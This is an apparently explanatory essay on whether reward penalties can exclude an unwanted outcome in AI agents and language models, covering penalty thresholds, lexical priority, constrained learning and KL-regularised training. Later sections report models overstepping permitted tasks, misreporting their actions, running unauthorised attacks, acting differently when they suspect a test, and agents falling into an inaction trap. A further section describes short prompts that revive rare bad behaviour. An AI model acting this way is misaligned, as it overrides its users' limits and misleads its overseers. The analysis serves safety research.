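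The hardness result says nothing against exclusion when cost is no object. Banihashem and colleagues prove that a solution exists whenever at least one policy avoids the forbidden actions, and the designer can find a solution easily by penalizing every forbidden action heavily. Call the discounted share of time that a policy spends in a state its occupancy, and let μ be the smallest positive occupancy of any state under any non-random policy. A penalty of at least

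(r_max − r_min + ε) / μ

on every forbidden action is enough, because a policy that uses one loses at least μ times the penalty from its score. This is the η argument once more. The designer doesn't even need to know μ exactly, since any positive number below it will do. The agent then chooses from the best of the permitted policies, to within ε, so the designer gives up almost no performance. What it cannot do efficiently, in general, is find out how much smaller the change could have been.

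## When every action carries some risk of the outcome

Penalties and bonuses can rule out Y' only if the agent has an action that carries no risk of Y', and many agents have none. Any car on the road has some chance of hitting someone, and an assistant that answers millions of people will probably infuriate one of them whatever it does. A large penalty can still make such an agent choose the lowest risk available, but it can't eliminate the risk.

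### The lowest available risk

Suppose the agent makes a single choice from a finite list and bears its losses in full. Let p_min be the lowest probability of Y' under any action, and let a* be the best action with that probability. The agent prefers a* to a riskier action a when

P > [r(a) − r(a*)] / [p_a(Y') − p_min].

If p_min is zero, this is the penalty threshold for a single choice. Otherwise the denominator is the difference between two risks, which can be much smaller than either.

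For example, suppose the AI assistant can only give extreme answers, but can soften them. Softening lowers the chance of a very dissatisfied person from 5% to 4% and the expected reward from 4.5 to 3.5. The assistant softens its answers only if the penalty exceeds 1/0.01 = 100. If softening removed the risk entirely for the same loss of reward, any penalty above 20 would be enough. Raising the penalty from 101 to a million doesn't reduce the probability of Y' any further, because 4% is the minimum.

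In tasks with many steps and no discounting, the minmax penalty of Nangue Tasse and colleagues is large enough to make the agent minimise the probability of Y'. With discounting, a large penalty makes the agent minimise the discounted probability instead, so it may delay Y' when it could have made it less likely. Suppose one policy produces Y' immediately with probability 0.5, while another is certain to produce it ten steps later. At γ = 0.9, the certain outcome counts for only 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so an agent facing a heavy penalty chooses the policy that is certain to produce Y'. This cannot happen when some policy avoids Y' altogether, because that policy's probability of Y' is zero with or without discounting.

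### How small risks add up

A risk that looks negligible in one round may not be negligible over a whole deployment. If Y' has probability q in each of N independent rounds, the chance that it occurs at least once is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For q = 0.0001, this gives:

| Rounds | Chance of Y' at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

To keep the total risk below 1% over 10,000 rounds, the agent would have to reduce the risk in each round to about one in a million.

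An agent that maximises expected reward gives no extra weight to the first occurrence of Y'. Suppose that in each round one action earns 1 more than the alternative and adds 0.0001 to the probability of Y', and that the agent incurs the penalty each time Y' occurs and then continues. The penalty has to exceed 10,000 to deter it, whether there is one round or 10,000. At a penalty of 9,000, the agent takes the extra risk every time. Over 10,000 rounds, it gains an average of 0.1 per round over the alternative, or 1,000 in total, and the chance that Y' occurs at least once is 63% or more.

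If the rounds never end and the risk never falls below some fixed positive level, Y' will eventually occur with probability one under every policy. An agent that only minimises the probability that Y' ever occurs therefore has no reason to prefer a risk of 1 in 10,000 per round to a risk of 1 in 100, although the average wait is 10,000 rounds rather than 100. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the discounted probabilities are about 0.01 and 0.50, so a penalty on Y' favours the longer wait.

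The total can stay below one over endless rounds only if the risk keeps shrinking, and shrinks fast enough. Let q_t be the probability that Y' occurs in round t if it has not occurred before. The chance that it never occurs is

(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)…

If no q_t equals 1, this product is positive exactly when the sum q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … is finite. The total risk is at most this sum.

If an agent's risk of producing Y' is 1/101 in the first round, 1/102 in the second and so on, the risk shrinks towards zero but the sum of the risks grows without limit. The chance that the agent has avoided Y' is 50% after 100 rounds and 1% after 9,900, and it keeps falling towards zero. If each of those risks is squared, their sum is finite and the chance of ever producing Y' is just under 1%. So an agent that becomes safer with experience is still certain to produce Y' eventually if its risk falls too slowly.

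### Infinite penalties

No finite penalty is large enough for every problem, which makes an infinite one tempting. The argument for it has four steps.

1. Give Y' a reward of −∞.
2. Any action that can produce Y' then has an expected reward of −∞, because infinity multiplied by a positive probability is still infinite and no finite reward can make up for it.
3. An avoiding action keeps its ordinary expected reward, if we count zero times infinity as zero.
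4. The agent therefore prefers an avoiding action to any action that risks Y'.

An infinite penalty guarantees that the agent avoids Y' if the agent has full liability and an action that carries no risk of Y'. This holds even where every finite penalty failed, as with the driver who could choose any probability p of Y' and gained √p by doing so. Any p above zero now has an expected value of −∞, so the driver chooses zero. Delay no longer weakens the penalty either, because infinity times γ^100 is still infinite. Under limited liability, an infinite penalty deters the agent no more than a large finite one.

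If every action risks Y', step 3 applies to none of them. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives the example of a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines would cure the disease, but they can cause a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously give the third. But if death has a value of −∞, all three medicines have an expected value of −∞, and so does giving nothing, so a doctor who maximises expected value may choose any of the four options. The doctor also can't prefer one death to two, since both are infinitely bad.

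The same thing can happen to an agent that has an action that avoids the outcome but isn't certain that it does. Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that almost any claim about the world has a probability above zero on a person's evidence. Agents that plan with a learned model often face this problem, because many such models give every outcome a positive probability. Such an agent would then value every action at −∞, including those that are in fact safe.

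### Putting the risk first

The usual solution is to compare actions in two stages. The agent first minimises the probability of Y', then breaks ties using everything else it cares about. Philosophers call this lexical priority because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

Smith represents the value of each outcome as a pair of numbers. A death has the value (−1, 0) and a mild headache (0, −1), so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. The expected values of the three medicines are (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), and giving no medicine has the value (−1, 0). The third medicine correctly ranks highest.

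But lexical priority can make the agent give up a large reward for a tiny reduction in risk. Suppose one action is worth 100 and has a 1 in a million chance of producing Y', while another is worth nothing and has a 0.9 in a million chance. The agent gives up 100 to reduce the probability of Y' by one in ten million, and it would do the same if the first action were worth a trillion. With an ordinary penalty, it would give up the 100 only if the penalty exceeded 100/0.0000001, or a billion.

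Two actions rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the other rewards would hardly ever influence the agent. An assistant that followed this rule would have almost no reason to be helpful. Its choices would also depend on differences too small to measure. The principal would need roughly a billion trials of each action to tell a risk of 1 in a million from one of 0.9 in a million.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes strict lexical priority as implausibly fanatical. In Smith's example, someone could drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, with a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a death on the way. Strict lexical priority would rule out the trip.

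Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Moral priorities under risk*, and Smith both respond by ignoring risks below some small cut-off. Lee-Stronach leaves these risks out of the description of the problem. Smith keeps them in the description, because new evidence might raise one of them above the cut-off, but leaves them out when calculating expected values.

Ignoring risks below a cut-off makes ordinary life possible again, but it no longer guarantees that the agent never produces the outcome, and small risks can still accumulate. If the agent ignores any risk up to 0.0001 per round, it may ignore a 63% chance of the outcome over 10,000 rounds. Smith also warns that a cut-off makes the theory unstable, partly because the result can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. If a 1% risk of Y' consists of a million equally likely ways for Y' to happen, each has a probability of only 1 in 100 million,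 and an agent that considers them one at a time could ignore them all. Smith proposes ignoring an outcome only if it would be abnormal, which is not the same as improbable.

### Absolute prohibitions and risk thresholds

Moral philosophers face a version of the principal's problem. Some ethical theories prohibit certain acts, such as knowingly punishing an innocent person, whatever good might come of them. Huemer sees three ways such a theory could treat an act that only might be of the prohibited kind. It could prohibit any risk of breaking the rule, which would rule out nearly everything, or prohibit only acts that are certain to break it, which would rule out almost nothing. It could also set a threshold, so that good enough consequences can justify a risk of, say, 5% but not one of 15%.

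Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue against the threshold with a case about two skiers. Each skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. The theory permits shooting a deliberate killer but absolutely prohibits shooting someone who doesn't realise what is happening. Suppose that each skier has an independent 8% chance of being unaware, and that the threshold is 10%. Each shot is permissible by itself, but the chance that at least one skier is unaware is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so shooting both is prohibited.

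One reply is to judge each shot separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia responds with the case of a marksman who can hit both skiers with a single bullet. That shot would be one act with a 15% risk, and the number of bullets seems unlikely to matter.

Another reply is to apply the threshold to the whole sequence of acts. Huemer objects that small risks add up. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 100,000, a far stricter standard than any real court could meet. If a million convictions each carried a risk close to that limit, about ten innocent people would go to prison. The chance of punishing at least one would be above 99.99%, far over the threshold, so the theory would have to prohibit the whole court system.

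Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the threshold by applying it to each person separately. Neither skier faces more than an 8% risk of being shot while unaware, so both shots are permissible. Huemer replies that several small risks might fall on the same person. He also describes a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, and killing a million innocent people. With a threshold of 10% per person, the soldier may destroy the city but not shoot the man. A limit per person is inadequate for a principal who wants Y' never to happen to anyone. An assistant with a million users could keep each user's risk of being infuriated at 1 in 1,000 and still infuriate a thousand of them on average.

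Huemer advises giving the prohibition a large but finite weight and multiplying that weight by the probability of breaking the prohibition, which is an ordinary penalty.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach show in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* that an absolutist can also use finite numbers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, this works by limiting the total value of the less important considerations. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000, then no number of lives saved can justify a certain killing, but a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10%. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, also find bounded values more promising than infinite ones. The drawback is that each further benefit must count for less than the one before. In Smith's view, this means valuing different people's wellbeing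 differently.

The same calculation gives the principal a guarantee. Let G be the largest difference in total ordinary reward between any two policies, and let P be a one-time penalty on Y'. An optimal agent accepts extra risk only if the reward is worth it, so its probability of producing Y' exceeds the lowest achievable probability by at most

G / P.

If G covers the whole run, the limit does too, so small risks can't slip past it one round at a time. If the agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each of 10,000 rounds, G is at most 10,000, and a penalty of a million keeps the extra risk to 1% over the entire run. (This assumes no discounting and full liability.)

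### "At most 5%" is a different kind of target

If even the safest policy carries some risk of Y', the principal may settle for limiting that risk to, for example, 5%. A large enough penalty will keep the risk within the limit whenever the lowest achievable risk is below it, but may sacrifice far more reward than necessary.

Suppose action A is worth 10 and produces Y' with probability 0.1, while action B is worth 0 and never produces it. An agent that chooses A with probability q has an expected reward of 10q and a risk of 0.1q. The best policy within the limit is to choose A half the time, which is worth 5. Under a penalty P, the agent's value is

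10q − 0.1qP = q(10 − 0.1P).

This is a straight line in q, so it is highest at one end unless it is flat. As in the one-in-ten example from Massiani and colleagues, the agent switches from always taking the risk to never taking it. Here the switch happens at P = 100, where every mixture does equally well. No fixed penalty makes the half-and-half mixture better than all the others.

The usual model for such limits is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The agent maximises its total reward while keeping other totals within limits. An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy without randomness, but with constraints the best policy may have to randomise, as it does here.

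A common way to solve a constrained problem is to replace the limit with a penalty of λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each unit by which the agent exceeds it. In the example, the agent maximises 10q − λ(0.1q − 0.05).

| λ | Agent's choice | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 10 |
| 50 | A | 7.5 |
| 100 | Any mixture | 5 |
| 150 | B | 7.5 |
| 200 | B | 10 |

The lowest number in the last column is 5, which is what the best permitted policy earns. The principal can therefore find the right penalty (100) and the right value (5) but still not know which policy achieves that value.

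*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this also happens when an agent makes a series of choices. Its agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. Choosing each move by tossing a fair coin solves the problem, and the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

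If rewards replace the two requirements, the agent earns λ₁ and λ₂ for time at the two sites and 1 for time at the base. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which is too much. If either is above 1, it stays at the site with the higher reward forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward.

### A penalty that changes as the agent runs

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by making the multipliers part of the state, so the agent can see the current penalty and respond to it. During training, the agent learns what to do for every value of the multipliers, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Once the agent is running, a simple program raises a multiplier after any period in which the agent falls short of the requirement, and lowers it, though never below zero, after any period in which the agent exceeds the requirement.

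In the choice between A and B, the rule changes the penalty after each round by a step size η times the amount by which the risk exceeded 0.05. With η = 40, choosing A raises the penalty by 2 and choosing B lowers it by 2. If the penalty starts at 99, the agent chooses A, which raises it to 101, then B, which lowers it to 99, and so on. The agent chooses each action half the time, although it does not follow the half-and-half policy in any round.

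Under certain assumptions, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and that its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. They tested the method on a simulated agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The program has to keep adjusting the multipliers for as long as the agent runs, because stopping at any point could leave the agent with a policy that doesn't meet the requirements.

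The method does not help a principal who wants Y' never to occur. The proof assumes that some policy does better than every requirement by a clear margin, which is impossible when the requirement is that Y' have zero probability. The guarantee also covers only long-run averages, so a disaster that happens once in an endless run would not count as a violation, because its average is zero. If the program can observe only whether Y' occurred, not how likely it was, Y' has to occur before the program can detect that the penalty is too low.

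Other methods add a running account of the agent's costs to the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a version that Sootla and colleagues published in 2022, in which the reward becomes −∞ once the agent's costs exceed a limit. This is meant to keep the agent within the limit with probability one. But if every action carries some risk of exceeding it, all the actions tie, just as the three medicines did. The 2026 paper instead adds the difference between two potentials to the reward, much as in potential-based shaping, which keeps the modified reward finite. The agent can then still compare its actions, and the paper's analysis bounds the size of the violations but doesn't rule them out.

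## From the optimal policy to the policy that training produces

The penalty thresholds derived so far apply to optimal policies, but a principal can only deploy the policy that training produces. A learning algorithm starts with some initial policy, tries actions and makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. It may never encounter the penalized outcome, and it usually represents the policy in a form that cannot give any action a probability of exactly zero. For language models, the usual training objective also rewards staying close to the initial policy, so even the policy that maximizes this objective gives Y' some probability.

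### A penalty has no effect until the outcome occurs

We calculated a threshold by assuming that the agent knows how likely each outcome is. An agent that learns by trial and error knows only the rewards it has received. If an action produces Y' with probability p, the agent has to take that action 1/p times on average to receive the penalty once. Until then, the size of the penalty doesn't affect what the agent learns.

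Suppose the AI assistant's extreme answer leaves one person in two thousand very dissatisfied and satisfies everyone else. If the assistant gives 1,000 extreme answers during training, there is a 61% chance that none of them produces Y'. In that case, it receives a reward of 10 for every extreme answer and an average of 7 for moderate ones, so it learns to give extreme answers. A penalty of a billion for Y' would not have changed this. Nor would a bonus for every outcome except Y', because both kinds of answer would have earned it every time.

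Some algorithms for training language models make the penalty's effect depend even more on how often Y' occurs. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) discusses group-relative methods, in which the model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model does not change. A penalty therefore matters only in groups where some attempts incur it and others do not, and these groups become rarer as the penalty succeeds. If 1% of attempts incur the penalty, a group of eight has a 7.7% chance of including at least one of them. If one attempt in 10,000 does, the chance is 0.08%.

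Bonuses have the same limitation, because an agent cannot earn a bonus for something it never tries. Li and Shi built a task in which the agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the change appeared to succeed but did nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its instructions stated the rule, and every method that relied on rewards alone ended with no successes. After one demonstration of the correct procedure, the agent learned to succeed every time on tasks it had not seen.

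An optimal agent needs only to have an avoiding action available. A learning agent also has to try it, or be shown it.

### Softmax policies never reach zero

Most neural networks that choose among a list of actions use a function called softmax. The network gives each action a score z, and the probability of action a is

exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_i),

where the sum runs over all the actions. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every action has a positive probability. A language model chooses each word, or part of a word, in this way. In principle it could therefore produce any text at all, although a computer may round an extremely small probability to zero.

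Training can still push the probability of a dangerous action towards zero, but the progress slows down. Suppose that one action always produces Y' and that, with the penalty included, it is worth Δ less than the only alternative. Let p be its current probability. If the algorithm adjusts the difference between the two scores in proportion to the gradient of expected reward, with a small step size k, each adjustment is kΔp(1 − p). This shrinks with p because an action that the policy rarely takes has little effect on its expected reward. When p is small, each update raises 1/p by about kΔ, so after t updates from an initial probability p₀,

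p ≈ 1 / (1/p₀ + kΔt).

With kΔ = 1 and p₀ = 1/101, the risks are roughly 1/101, 1/102 and so on, as before. An agent that acts once between updates and never stops learning will therefore eventually produce Y'. A larger penalty makes the probability fall faster, but the sum of the risks still grows without limit as long as the steps remain small.

The principal could have the trained agent always take its most probable action. This kept Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents out of the lava in the final tests, but it works by removing the other actions rather than penalizing them through the reward. It prevents Y' only if the dangerous action is never the most probable one in any situation the agent meets.

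### The objective used for language models

A developer who trains a language model with rewards starts from a model that already writes fluently. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why maximising reward alone would ruin it. The optimal policy would put all its probability on the texts with the highest reward, and if one text scored highest, the model would produce nothing else. It would never produce Y', but it would also lose nearly everything that made it useful. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

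The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, and π(y) the probability under the new model. Training then maximises

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π, π₀), where KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight β sets how much extra reward the new model needs to offset a given divergence.

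The optimal policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof.

1. Let Z be the sum of π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and let π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z.
2. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β·log Z.
3. Substituting this into the objective and cancelling log π₀ gives β·log Z − β·KL(π, π*).
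4. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore π*, and there is no other.

The formula is much older than language models. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts, it is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, and researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning had already derived it several times.

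Suppose the starting model produces Y' with probability 1%, and the developer gives Y' a reward of −10β and every other answer a reward of zero. The weight of Y' falls from 0.01 to 0.01 × e^(−10), or about 4.5 in 10 million. The weights of the other answers still add up to 0.99, so after rescaling all the weights to sum to 1, the probability of Y' is about 4.6 in 10 million. Y' then has about a 37% chance of occurring at least once in a million independent uses.

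| Penalty on Y' | Probability per use | At least once in a million uses | At least once in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5β | 6.8 in 100,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10β | 4.6 in 10 million | 37% | nearly 100% |
| 15β | 3.1 in a billion | 0.3% | 95% |
| 20β | 2.1 in 100 billion | 0.002% | 2.1% |

No finite penalty excludes Y' here, but the risk falls quickly. Each additional 2.3β of penalty divides the risk by ten, so a penalty of about 21β would keep the chance of Y' below 1% over a billion uses. A principal who can accept a tiny risk might be satisfied with this.

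The first of two reasons for caution is that the model controls its answers but not their consequences. If an answer infuriates one reader in twenty, giving it lowers the expected reward by only a twentieth of the penalty. The developer then needs a penalty of 200β, instead of 10β, to reduce that answer's probability by the same factor.

The other is that making a small probability even smaller barely changes the objective. With the penalty of 10β, a model that produces Y' once in 100,000 uses scores only about 0.00002β below the optimum, although it produces Y' about 22 times as often as the optimal policy. Over a million uses, it produces Y' ten times on average, whereas the optimal policy has roughly a 37% chance of producing it at all. An algorithm can therefore come extremely close to the best possible score and still produce a model whose risk is far from the one in the table.

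Korbak and colleagues also consider a dialogue system that must never curse. They would multiply the starting probability of each text by 0 if it contains a curse and by 1 otherwise, then rescale. (The definition printed in the paper swaps these two values.) The resulting distribution is the limit as the penalty for cursing goes to infinity. A softmax model cannot match it exactly, but the developer can sample from it by discarding any text that contains a curse and generating another.

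A gentler version of this is to generate N answers and keep the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that this method comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model. If Y' has the lowest reward of any answer, it is kept only when all N answers are Y'. If the starting model produces Y' with probability 1% and N = 4, this happens on average once in 100 million uses.

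In tasks with many steps, the optimal policy has the same form at every step. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the best total still achievable after the action replaces the immediate reward in the formula. A dangerous action that the starting model might take therefore keeps some probability at every step where it is available.

Training only approximates the optimal policy. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that widely used algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimise substitutes for the objective. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from where it started. The table therefore describes the optimal policy, and the trained model may be better or worse.

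### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

The calculation above treats every use as the same, but some users choose their prompts to make the model misbehave. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a short prompt can make a rare behaviour likely again.

They score every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good behaviour. They then treat the language model as a mixture of two sources of text, a bad one with weight α and a good one with weight 1 − α. Bayes' rule updates these weights as the model reads a prompt. The bad source gains weight if it is more likely than the good one to produce that prompt.

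The theorem needs two assumptions about the bad source. Its next sentence must have an expected score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. It must also remain distinguishable from the good source, so that after any amount of text from the bad source, the average KL divergence between their predictions for the next sentence stays above some positive number d. (The paper calls this number β, but it is unrelated to the weight β in the training objective.)

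Each sentence from the bad source then raises the logarithm of its odds by more than d, on average. Theorem 1 states that for any ε above zero, there is a prompt that brings the model's expected score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

[log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / d.

With α at one in a million, ε = 0.1 and d = 5, the formula gives about 3.5 sentences. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, reducing α further adds little protection. If a penalty reduced α by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, the required length would grow by only two sentences. Choosing the best of n answers adds even less, log(n)/d sentences.

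Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, which its developer had already trained to behave well. They trained a copy to behave badly and used its sentences as prompts for the original. The original's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted, and a standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They estimated that d was five times as large for this model as for the version without safety training. From this they conjecture that such training might make bad behaviour rarer in ordinary use but easier to trigger deliberately.

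The paper's abstract claims more than the theorem proves. It states that suitable prompts exist for any behaviour with a positive probability, but a positive probability is not enough. If a model writes a bad sentence one time in a billion, regardless of what came before, no prompt can make it behave worse. Such a model does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions because it contains no source that behaves badly sentence after sentence.

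It is unknown whether real models satisfy the assumptions. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so they used a separately trained copy. They also acknowledge that scoring single sentences simplifies what people mean by behaviour. I think the experiment makes the mechanism plausible for attitudes that a model can express consistently, such as being disagreeable. It is weaker evidence about an outcome that depends on a single rare mistake.

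### Forecasting failures that testing misses

Risk can vary greatly between prompts even when nobody designs them to exploit a particular model. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts and then serves millions of users will probably miss the riskiest ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to estimate how risky those prompts will be.

Jones and colleagues start with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. The highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts rises as the set grows. They found that this growth often follows a power law, in which −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts is multiplied by ten, where p is the highest elicitation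 probability.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 0.01. Then −log p has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of 0.1, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a probability of 0.32. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

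They tried this on four models from Anthropic, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model generated 100,000 requests. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test prompts.

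Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer across a deployment would contain the harmful text. This chance could be high even when no single prompt had a high probability of eliciting it.

The method also gave good forecasts for some non-adversarial uses. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked each assistant multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues note that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in other situations.

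Their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test set, and the test prompts came from the same source as the later ones. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method works when users adapt their prompts to the model or use it for something new. A principal can use the forecasts to find that a penalty has left too much risk, but not to establish that the risk is zero.

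### Training with penalties on specific actions

The experiments in *RLVP* compare agents trained with and without penalties for breaking rules. Li and Shi are concerned with assistants that make phone calls for people and should not call outside business hours or skip a bank's identity checks. An agent that breaks such a rule may still complete its task, so rewarding only success gives it no incentive to obey.

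In their method, a program checks every action against fixed rules. It penalises an action that breaks a rule, gives a credit for one that meets a requirement, and keeps the reward for completing the task. The penalties apply to individual actions, not to outcomes. The agent also sees a few demonstrations of correct behaviour, and the penalties and credits fade out once it reliably follows the rules.

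Most of the tests used Qwen3 language models on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, with rules such as reading a file before changing it. Agents trained only on success broke a rule in almost every episode. Agents trained with the full method followed every rule in nearly all episodes and still completed most tasks. Results were similar for models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters.

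The results on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which the agent types real commands into a computer, show more clearly how much penalized behavior can remain after training. The penalties covered destructive actions such as deleting a database.

| Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, five runs | Success reward only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
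| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in tasks completed is within the variation between runs. The penalties reduced violations by more than 80% without making the agent passive, but the agent still averaged 0.66 violations per episode. Li and Shi do not separate the possible reasons, such as too little training or too small a penalty, so this figure does not establish a limit on what penalties can do.

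They draw four rules from their experiments.

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can check, never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. Keep the reward for completing the task, and never train on a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes takes the correct action early in training, and choose checks that it cannot trick.

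The second and third rules are based partly on the results of training without them. In a separate experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model tried to prove theorems and received a penalty for every mistaken step, but no credit for correct steps and no reward for a finished proof. All three runs ended with almost no successes. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap, because the easiest way to avoid mistakes is not to try. When they added a credit for correct steps, one run reached a success rate of 100%, but the other two still collapsed. On the simulated office tasks, which kept the reward for success, agents without the credits and demonstrations did not reliably complete their tasks while following the rules.

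The model in the inaction trap does what an optimal agent would do. If doing nothing avoids every penalty without lowering the agent's reward, it is the best way to avoid them. The penalties prevent the mistakes, but the principal is left with an agent that does no work.

Li and Shi tested agents on new tasks of the same kind, so the experiments don't show whether the agents would follow the rules under very different conditions. One of them works for Pine AI, which sells phone assistants like the ones they describe, and a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction. Independent replication would therefore be especially useful.

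### Evidence from deployed models

Developers rarely publish the rewards they use for their most capable models, which makes those models poor evidence about penalties. On September 28, 2026, for example, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do without checking with the user. It also sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

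OpenAI has not published the training rewards, so outsiders don't know whether the model received a penalty for exceeding its permissions, how large any penalty was or how often the model incurred it. The case therefore doesn't test whether penalties work. OpenAI still has to investigate why the model did worse than its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

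According to the same report, the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A principal who penalises overstepping and rewards persistence faces a similar trade-off, but nothing public shows that OpenAI trained the model this way.

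The published tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra show how much a measured rate can depend on the test. OpenAI reports that this model stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists changes to "grading during reinforcement learning" among the improvements. The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite in simulated cybersecurity tasks, where GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*). In some runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway.

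The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. Both findings could be correct, since they come from different tasks and conditions. A principal who had seen only the first results would have had little warning of the second.

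## When the penalty depends on detecting the outcome

A training program can penalise an outcome only if it detects that the outcome has occurred. The thresholds derived so far assume that it always does. In practice, the penalty depends on a measurement, such as a survey answer, a log entry or another model's verdict, and the agent has a reason to avoid only what the measurement detects.

### A detector that makes mistakes

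Suppose a detector fires with probability d when Y' occurs and with probability f when it doesn't, and the agent loses C whenever it fires. On average, Y' then costs the agent Cd and any other outcome costs it Cf. The difference, C(d − f), is the effective penalty on Y'. If an ordinary penalty would have to exceed some threshold T, then C has to exceed

T / (d − f).

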